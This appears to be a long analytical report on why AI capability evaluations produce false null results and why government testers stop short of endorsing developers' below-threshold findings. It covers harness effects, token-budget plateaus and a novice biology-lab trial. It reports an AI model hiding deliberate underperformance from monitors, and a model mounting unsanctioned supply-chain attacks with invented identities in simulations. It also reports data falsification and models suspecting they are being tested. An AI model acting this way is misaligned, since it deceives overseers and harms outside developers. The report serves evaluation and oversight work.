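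OpenAI ran into the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's low scores puzzled staff because it had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. In one of the benchmark's games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. The low scores had been a false null result, meaning the model had the ability but the test caused it to fail. OpenAI noticed because the scores didn't fit what it already knew about the model. A government tester who has had a model for a week knows much less about it and may not be surprised by a low score.

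ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions, and keeps the Standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Scores from one harness can't be meaningfully compared with scores from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one of TNW's own, made this comparison by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

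The higher score matters more when deciding whether a model is below a threshold, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best with that model. Testers should do the same, and should ask the developer which features its own staff use to get good results.

### Failures caused by the test

A poor harness is one of several ordinary causes of false null results. The test environment may be broken, so that the right action has no effect. The model may refuse, or run out of tokens or time while still making progress. These causes can look identical in a table of scores, but a tester can often tell them apart by reading the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did.

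Refusals alone can determine whether a model scores above or below a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a cut-off of 80% for the High level. Astra scored 63.33%, which corresponds to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete safe answers, and six wrong answers. When OpenAI counted all 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the cut-off.

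That adjustment is deliberately generous, since Astra might not have known all 16 answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology knowledge separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Under that rule, Astra would score 38 out of 44 (86%) on OpenAI's test, still above the cut-off. The raw score would therefore have been misleading under either correction. Testing a helpful-only version of the model would avoid most of this guesswork.

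A faulty grader is harder to notice, because the model may have done everything right. OpenAI ran one public cyber benchmark whose grader could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, which limited the scores' accuracy. OpenAI added an AI agent that audited the model's whole run before deciding whether to count it. OpenAI also reported the fix to the benchmark's maintainer. Testers can catch some of these faults before they receive the model by having a person or an older model solve each task and checking that the grader accepts the solution.

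When a model runs out of budget, its last actions can indicate whether a longer run would help. The tester should extend the run if the model was still finding new information and taking sensible steps. If it had repeated the same failed action for hours, more tokens would probably not have helped, though a different harness might have helped it recover. AISI's explanation of the Cooling Tower failure shows what reading a model's actions can add to a score.

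A short testing window may not leave enough time to read the records of a model's attempts. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens in total. Much of that is text the model rereads, but testers would still need software to find the parts worth reading. The records can also have gaps. When AISI tested Astra, some summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, including up to 80% of them in long simulated attacks. Without these summaries, testers can see what the model did but have to guess why it gave up.

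Nor do transcripts settle whether a model was trying, since Astra could usually hide deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

### When a flat curve supports an upper bound

If a model's score stops improving as a tester repeatedly raises the budget, that is much better evidence for an upper bound on its ability than a failure at a single budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a test provides little information, by checking whether extra computing power still lets the model complete new tasks.

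The strength of evidence from a plateau depends partly on the number of attempts, because a plateau means that no more attempts succeeded as the budget grew. If a tester extends 30 unfinished attempts from 50 million to 100 million tokens and none succeeds, the zero-success bound implies that such an extension would probably make fewer than 9.5% of unfinished attempts succeed. With only five unfinished attempts, the limit is 45%, so the apparent plateau is very weak evidence that more tokens wouldn't help.

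A curve can also be flat because the tasks are badly chosen. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the curve stays flat if all the problems are too hard, because the model rarely reaches a correct answer. A model that scores zero at every budget might be far from the ability or just short of it. The tester would learn more from tasks of graded difficulty. If the curve rose on the easier tasks and then levelled off, that would at least show that the harness works and that the model can use a larger budget.

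McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones and found that two levelled off, for different reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. The three models in between were still improving.

Even a convincing plateau applies only to one way of using the token budget. On the medical conversations, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and the rest of a 10-million-token budget added almost nothing. Yet the best of several answers scored about 14 points higher on average than the first. Part of this gain depends on being able to pick out the best answer. An attacker who can test the answers can do this, so testers should try many short attempts as well as a few long ones before concluding that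 performance has levelled off.

Testers also can't reuse a token budget set for an older model. AISI says that until late 2025 extra tokens rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, GPT-4o's results level off early, while those of the newest models climb steeply beyond a million tokens. A budget that was more than enough for GPT-4o would have hidden most of what Mythos Preview could do.

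AISI and Irregular calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the token budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. For someone with limited money, it is sensible to stop at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. Results at that budget are not an upper bound on the model's ability, since a state that wants one particular target will pay for inefficient attempts. Token prices also fall, so a budget that only a state can afford today may become affordable to a criminal group while the model is still in use.

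A tester can reasonably treat a plateau as an upper bound if it holds over at least one large increase in budget, with enough attempts, in more than one good harness, and at budgets beyond what the relevant attacker could afford. The tester can then say that more computing power is unlikely to take this checkpoint over the cut-off on these tasks. A few weeks may be enough to establish this for short tasks if the harnesses are ready beforehand. This approach would not have worked for cyber abilities with any of the ten models in AISI's exercises, because none of their curves had flattened.

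AISI found that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and may help less when feedback is slow or absent. A model answering biology questions about laboratory work usually gets no feedback, so its score may well level off early as computing power increases. But an attacker with a laboratory could try the model's advice, report what went wrong and ask again. On the specialist-knowledge questions, repeated answers added about 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and about nine when they did not. A test without feedback could therefore badly underestimate what the same model would contribute to a project in which people carry out the experiments, even if its score has levelled off.

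## A trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

An amateur using a model in a laboratory has to understand its advice, notice when it is wrong and do the work by hand, so test scores alone can't show how much the model would help. A more direct way is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then count how many in each group succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind, run by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts.

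### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They had equipment and materials, but no instructions or technical help. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

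The five tasks used low-risk materials to imitate stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of three core tasks as their main measure of success. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most forecasters had expected a large benefit. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median predictions were that 27% of people with AI would complete the tasks and 12% of those without it.

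### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

The trial was also much less able to detect an effect than its designers intended. They had chosen its size to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose a tester had thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled the odds and an 80% chance that it had no effect. After learning only that the result was not significant, the tester should still put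 the chance of a doubling at about 14%.

Some results suggested that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

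To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The interval would rule out AI reaching a threshold set at tripling the chance of success at such a task, but not one set at a doubling or a 50% increase. It is also compatible with AI making no difference or slightly reducing the chance of success. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI more than doubles the chance of success is roughly one in eight.

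The interval excludes a fivefold increase from 5% to 25%, the effect that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to consider. The trial is therefore quite good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have an effect of that size on novices. If a future trial found an effect that large, the median forecaster would raise the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

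However, the 1.42 estimate is for a single task, and a threshold usually concerns a whole project. A 1.42-fold advantage at each of three independent stages would give a combined advantage of almost threefold. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), but a real project has more stages than the trial did. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also doesn't specify a multiple, so someone would have to decide how much help counts as "significant" before comparing the threshold with either interval.

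### How many people it would take to exclude a doubling

Ruling out a doubling of the success rate is a form of equivalence testing with a margin of 2. Suppose that AI makes no difference and that 6% of each group completes the core tasks, about the rate in the trial. The researchers want a 90% chance that the 95% upper limit on the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's will fall below 2.

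The usual calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio. With *n* people in each group and a success rate of *p*, the variance of the logarithm is about 2(1 − *p*)/(*np*). The distance between no effect and a doubling is ln 2, or 0.693. This has to equal at least 2.93 standard errors, of which 1.645 are for the 95% limit and 1.282 for the 90% chance. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2 × (1 − *p*)/*p* × (2.93/ln 2)² = 2 × 15.7 × 17.9 ≈ 560

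The trial would have needed about 1,120 people, more than seven times as many as it had. The table shows how the number changes under other assumptions.

| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Increase to exclude | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | Threefold | 440 |
| 6% | 6% | Twofold | 1,120 |
| 6% | 8.4% | Twofold | 3,580 |
| 30% | 30% | Twofold | 170 |

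If AI really raises the success rate by 40%, as the estimate for a typical task suggests, the researchers have to distinguish a 40% increase from a doubling. That takes more than three times as many participants as they would need if AI had no effect. Easier tasks sharply reduce the number of participants needed, but their results are less direct evidence about whether someone could complete the whole sequence.

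Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 1,120 people would cost about $14 million, more than CAISI's annual budget. The total might be lower because some costs would not grow with the number of participants. If Active Site used the same laboratory for groups of the same size, the larger trial would take more than a year to run in eight-week rounds.

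### The trial and the testing window

The trial's eight weeks in the laboratory were longer than most testing windows, and they were only a small part of the work. According to METR, four people spent over a year on the project, designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. Righetti writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

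Active Site published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The magazine article *Bio hazards* (2026) reports that developers had by then released four new frontier models with better biological abilities. The models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five sessions.

Anthropic had to choose protections for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, before the trial began, and it chose the stricter ones. Having the results in time might not have changed that decision, because the trial could not rule out a doubling and participants could switch between several companies' models.

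### AISI's studies of people using AI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also compared non-experts who had AI with those who had only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An AI grader scored the protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant an essential component was missing. AISI checked the feasibility of selected protocols in a laboratory.

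This is strong evidence that AI helped, but 4.7 times the odds does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, and a 50% rate to about 82%. AISI doesn't publish the success rates with and without AI alongside the ratio. Its result is consistent with Active Site's, because a novice may get a feasible plan from a model and still be unable to carry it out.

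AISI's laboratory studies are closer to the Active Site trial, but it has published much less about them. It says that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not report how many people took part, their success rates or any comparison group. Hong and colleagues cite the Trends Report and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study of people with no laboratory experience, as examples of hands-on research that had been small, short or both.

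AISI's finding can't show how much the model helped because there was no comparison group. In Active Site's trial, four novices with AI also completed a hard sequence, but so did five without it. The link between heavier use and success could mean that the model helped, or that persistent people both asked more questions and finished more tasks. In Active Site's easiest core task, heavier users were not significantly more successful.

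The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless claimed that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work that "would previously have been out of reach". The published details of the laboratory studies are not enough to support this claim, though it may be true. The press release also said that AISI's report was not an assessment of real-world risk. AISI says it aims to publish more of this research.

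AISI also commissioned a randomised trial in cybersecurity from RAND, a research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and about half had access to AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most estimates of its effect were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills.

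Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's 32-step network attack by then, so the findings about Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were weak evidence about the strongest models.

### Running trials continuously

Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months, or perhaps a continuous one that recruits new participants as new models come out. He thinks AI safety institutes could run the trials. Developers and testers would still use quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would check how well those benchmarks predict how much help novices actually get.

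A continuous trial could save money by comparing several models with the same internet-only group. If that group were very large, each new model would need only about 280 participants to rule out a doubling, under the same assumptions as the 1,120-person trial. But four important new models every six months would still require about 1,120 participants using AI in that time. Researchers would also need to replace the internet-only group regularly, because websites and people's skills change.

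In the meantime, a tester could apply an old result to a new model that does no better than the old ones on relevant benchmarks. But a null result is much harder to apply to a stronger model. Better advice might not help much if the novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, but a better model could change the result if they failed because the old models gave them bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. It showed that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The paper contrasts this with a 2026 model that recommends the right materials and method where a 2025 model recommended the wrong ones. The 2025 null result is therefore a poor basis for endorsing a determination that the newer model is below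 a danger threshold, although the comparison doesn't prove that novices would succeed with it.

Results for an old model can also become outdated as people get better at using it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. *Bio hazards* reported in May that Active Site was especially interested in how much AI helps skilled users and expected to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

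It would take several trials before anyone could rely on benchmarks to fill the gaps. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The trial suggests that a model can score this high and still give novices little help, but a single trial can't show at what score the help becomes dangerous. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A trial of the same size would have little chance of distinguishing 7% from 5%.

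Righetti's plan also depends on decisions being reversible. If a later trial finds a large effect, a developer can strengthen the safeguards only if it still controls access to its model. It loses that control when it publishes the model for anyone to download.

A trial with novices would be most useful for thresholds such as CB-1, where a strong null result might persuade Anthropic that its default assumption was too cautious. It would be much less useful for CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level in biology, which concern experts or well-resourced teams. Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to create something new. Researchers couldn't test the threshold directly for the most dangerous work, since making parts of a biological weapon to measure AI's contribution would probably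 violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

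## What government testers have said about the models they tested

Righetti's novice trial took more than a year, while most government tests take weeks. The British and American institutes have published reports on some of the models they tested in these short evaluations. The reports describe what a model could do, how it compared with other models, and sometimes where it failed. But no government body appears to have publicly endorsed, in its own words, a developer's finding that a model was below a danger threshold.

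### Two joint reports from 2024

In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), as they were then called, published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had access to each model for what they called a limited period before its release. They compared both models with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet.

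The table combines the main results from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
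| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models solved. Otherwise, the institutes concluded, it performed largely on par with them.

A comparison like this could be a step towards endorsing a new model. If people have used a model for months without causing a catastrophe, and a new model can do no more, the new model probably adds little danger. In a longer technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that three of the comparison models had been public for months, which gave the institutes a reference point for thinking about o1's effects in the world. They did not conclude that o1 added little danger, and they gave reasons to be careful with such comparisons. Their software might suit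 one model better than another, and they mostly gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, regardless of cost.

The older models' scores also changed between the two reports. UK AISI described its hacking challenges the same way both times, as a set of 47, of which 32 were private. At apprentice level, the best score among the four older models (including the upgraded Sonnet) was 36% in November and 46% in December. Their best score on general reasoning rose from 47% to 58%, and on the American machine-learning tasks it fell from 57% to 49%. If all four models took every test both times, some scores changed by about ten points without any change in the models, perhaps because the institutes had altered the tools, the tasks or the number of attempts. A tester using these suites could therefore hardly have endorsed a determination that depended on a gap of ten points or less.

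The two documents on o1 give different scores for it at apprentice level. The summary gives 36%, well behind the best comparison model, while the technical report gives 46%, matching that model.

US AISI's biology results for Sonnet show that a reassuring finding can depend on whether the model has tools. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. US AISI then gave it bioinformatics tools (programs for analysing biological data such as DNA sequences), and its scores rose, sometimes above those of the experts. A tester who had run only the version without tools could reasonably have concluded that the model was mostly below expert level.

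UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

The institutes got a much clearer result when they tested Sonnet's safeguards, which both could get round routinely or in most cases. They added that this result alone could not determine the model's risks, since a developer may have other protections.

### The limits the institutes put on their o1 findings

The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they said a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests. The model's low scores could therefore reflect a real weakness or a fault in that version. For example, it solved half of the British software tasks, while the best comparison model solved two-thirds.

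According to the technical report, the testers first ran the model on a small set of practice tasks, read the results by hand, and fixed problems in the prompts and test environments. They then ran the full tests, found that some faults remained, went back to the practice tasks, and ran everything again. Even after this, they expected real users to discover techniques that would improve the model's performance. They had also spent significantly less on each task than a person would have charged to do it.

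The institutes said that clearer conclusions would require more testing time, more resources, more agent designs, and monitoring of the released model under realistic conditions. A government could arrange the first three before a release, but the monitoring can only happen afterward, so any pre-release verdict will lack some of the evidence the testers wanted.

The number of tasks also limits how precise the scores are. The institutes give each score a standard error, which measures how much it might vary with a different sample of tasks. For o1's score of 45% on the 40 public hacking challenges, their formula gives a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 29% to 61%. The institutes say their error bars don't include the effect of a better agent design. If a developer had set a cut-off of 50% on this test, o1 would have scored below it,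 but the interval would have extended well above it.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to treat them as an indication of whether any system "is safe or appropriate for release". That warning also rules out citing the report as evidence that o1 was unsafe to release. It does not directly address capability thresholds, so a tester could accept it and still say that a model probably lacked a particular ability.

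Neither summary mentions Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds, although UK AISI knew about such thresholds. Its index of posts shows that it announced a conference on frontier safety frameworks in September 2024. On 14 November, five days before the Sonnet report, it posted a template for inability arguments by Goemans and colleagues. UK AISI graded its hacking challenges by the template's two skill levels, and o1 solved 79% of those for technical non-experts and 46% of those for cybersecurity apprentices within ten attempts. These scores are the kind of evidence needed for an argument based on the template, but the institutes drew no conclusion from them about a threshold in their summary.

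The developers saw the findings before release, but the public did not see them until four weeks after Anthropic released Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. Even a firm endorsement would have come too late to affect what outsiders thought of either release decision at the time.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI's next report with a single model's name in the title came about 16 months after the o1 report. Raconteur, a business magazine, wrote in an undated article that the institute had published performance tests on only two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI kept testing during those months, and in November 2025 it published some findings from its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The evaluations covered three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

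In April 2026, AISI published its report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, and it was the first to finish the 32-step network attack. AISI concluded, as a lower bound, that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

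AISI gave no upper bound on Mythos Preview's abilities and left open whether it could attack industrial equipment or well-defended systems. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is about hardened targets, so AISI's report would have neither supported nor refuted a developer's claim that the model was below a threshold worded like that one.

AISI planned to build simulations with active monitoring, protective software on each machine and a real-time response to incidents. A model's failure in those simulations would be more relevant to a threshold about hardened targets, so an endorsement might become more realistic. In its April report, AISI advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep logs. The report reads like a warning to defenders and was probably not meant to check Anthropic's determinations.

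AISI similarly called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its attack simulations. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already outperformed GPT-5.5. A model's ranking can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when the test was sound.

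AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's final version of them. This disclosure is useful because readers could otherwise have assumed that AISI had found the final safeguards adequate. OpenAI's system card for the model has a section on AISI's cyber safeguard testing, but such tests do not show whether the model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

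### What AISI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI published the first account of AISI's work on Astra in the model's system card on 3 September 2026. AISI had designed a new test of what the model would do when a task went badly. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real system.

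In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code as a contribution to a project, invented identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions first to gain their trust. OpenAI reports that this happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Two in 500 is 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.3%, which is low for a single task, but a company running thousands of tasks would expect to see it happen.

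AISI was cautious about this result because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the test is much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But AISI noted that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. AISI was running further experiments.

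AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. OpenAI's summary does not give the number of runs, so readers can't use the zero-success bound to calculate an upper limit on the rate of sabotage. AISI warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of undesired behaviour and might miss other kinds.

The supply-chain result is probably the closest the public record comes to a government tester contradicting a developer. OpenAI presents Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. In one test, OpenAI planted a vulnerable server that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the server in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported in its own post that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.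 Both results could be right, because the situations were different. Together they suggest that OpenAI's claim holds in some settings but not others. OpenAI had added a warning to the card on 9 September that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

However, this disagreement is about what Astra tends to do, while OpenAI's below-threshold determinations are about what it can do. The outside biology tests described in the card came from SecureBio, a private organisation, and the chapter on AI self-improvement describes only OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI does mention one AISI finding about Astra's abilities, that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. This matters for monitoring, since a model that needs to write less gives its monitors less to read, but it does not show whether Astra is below Critical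 in biology or below High in self-improvement.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, was more explicit about the limits of its own null result. It tested a near-final version of Astra over three days, with high-throughput access for two of them. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, because the testing was brief and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested. A government report on a model's abilities could easily include a similar caveat about each null result.

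### Rankings of Chinese models

CAISI's 2026 publications include evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its evaluation on 1 May. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, which trailed the strongest American models. In another study in July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

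These are rankings, which can't place a model above or below a threshold unless someone already knows which side one of the ranked models is on. Anthropic places a model below a threshold if it does no better than a model already known to be below it, and AISI's estimate of the delay could help a government do the same. But no government appears to have publicly accepted any model as a starting point for this comparison.

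CAISI has probably learned much more about American models than it has published. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that every major American developer was taking part in the voluntary programme. NIST says the agreements also allow CAISI to assess models after release, so it could in principle check its earlier conclusions against how people use a model.

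### "External testing" in system cards

Developers sometimes cite outside tests to support their own determinations. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that external testing was consistent with its finding about AI research. This is Anthropic's description and does not amount to a government endorsement. The phrase "external testing", also the title of a section in the autonomy chapter of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, can include tests by private evaluators as well as government ones. For Mythos 5, the outside evaluator whose results bore on the research threshold was METR, a private organisation.

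When testers describe their results as "consistent" with a developer's view, readers learn only that the testers did not refute that view, because a weak test that finds nothing is usually consistent with a model being on either side of a threshold.

Government testers have said even less about Google's models. AISI agreed to expand its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but its index had no post about that model by 26 October.

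### The verdicts side by side

| Model | Published | Length of access | Version tested | Kind of claim | Developer's threshold mentioned | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | "Limited period" | Pre-release access | Comparison; safeguards broken | Not in the summary | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 | December 2024 | "Limited period" | Early version with tool faults and without all safeguards | Comparison; extra ability in cryptography | Not in the summary | US AISI and UK AISI |
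| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not stated | Not specified | Capability shown; one simulation failed | No | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Not stated in AISI's summary | Final safeguards not verified | Capability shown; comparison | Not in AISI's summary | AI Security Institute; Digital Watch on safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | Not stated in AISI's summary | Open models | Comparison | Not in AISI's summary | AI Security Institute |
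| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not stated in AISI's summary | Not stated in AISI's summary | Comparison | Not in AISI's summary | AI Security Institute, jointly with CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not stated in the card's account | Not stated in the card's account | Harmful behaviour shown; no research sabotage found | Not in the card's account of AISI's tests | OpenAI, then AISI |

In these entries, government testers neither endorsed nor refuted a determination that a model was below a danger threshold. OpenAI moved Astra up to Critical in cybersecurity based on its own investigation.

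The table is also a biased sample. AISI's index lists only six posts from November 2024 to October 2026 whose titles name the model under test. A model that does something new and alarming is a much more obvious subject for a post than one that does badly on every test. Medical research has the same problem when trials that find no effect go unpublished. An endorsement of a developer's determination would normally rest on a well-supported null result, which testers have the least reason to publish. AISI or CAISI may have told a developer privately that its determination looked right without anyone outside knowing.

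### Why testers stop short of an endorsement

The explanation is partly technical. Testers who expect a model to do better with more effort, as the institutes did with o1 and AISI later did with Mythos Preview, have good reason not to say that it can't do something.

Government testers may also see it as somebody else's job to say whether a company applied its own framework correctly. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's role as understanding what frontier models can do and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". That covers reporting a risk, but a tester who finds none has nothing to surface, and the description doesn't require them to assess how the company used its framework. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the American government, and its role covers testing, joint research and best practice, which doesn't obviously include such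 an assessment either.

Secrecy makes it harder to endorse a model persuasively. To convince outsiders that a null result is meaningful, a tester has to show that the test was strong, and in biology that could reveal which tasks a weapons project would find difficult. The institute could publish its verdict and keep the evidence secret, but outsiders would then have to trust it. If it also showed the evidence to a few cleared experts and published their opinion of the test, outsiders would have a little more to rely on.

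Testers probably also worry about seeming to certify a product. In the o1 report, the institutes said that their comparisons did not endorse any system's capabilities or suitability, and that naming a commercial product did not mean recommending it. A company could quote an endorsement in its advertising. If a government said a model was below the threshold and the model later helped someone cause serious harm, the government would get more of the blame than if it had said nothing. Publicly refuting a developer's claim could also threaten AISI's access to models, which depends on developers' goodwill. The safest thing for either institute to publish is therefore a list of what the model did.

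The worry about certification can't fully explain this, though. On 26 October 2026, AISI published a study of data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI concluded that filtering was an effective and selective safeguard for openly available protein models, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning. AISI is evidently willing to say that a safety measure works, and to state its limits, when it has done the experiment. A statement about a company's new product carries more commercial weight than one about a technique, but it could take much the same form: the tests support the developer's conclusion, under these conditions and up to this level of effort.

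The technical problem seems to be the most basic of the four. A minister could widen AISI's role by letter, and officials could agree on wording that doesn't imply certification, but neither change would help if the tests could not distinguish a model just below a threshold from one just above it.

### What silence from a government means

OpenAI's president reportedly said that the government had asked for no changes to Astra, but this does not establish that the government approved of the model. The government may have found no problems, found problems that it thought OpenAI's safeguards would handle, or had no time to look closely. Officials may also have doubted that they could demand changes under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so in that area the government had no below-threshold determination to object to.

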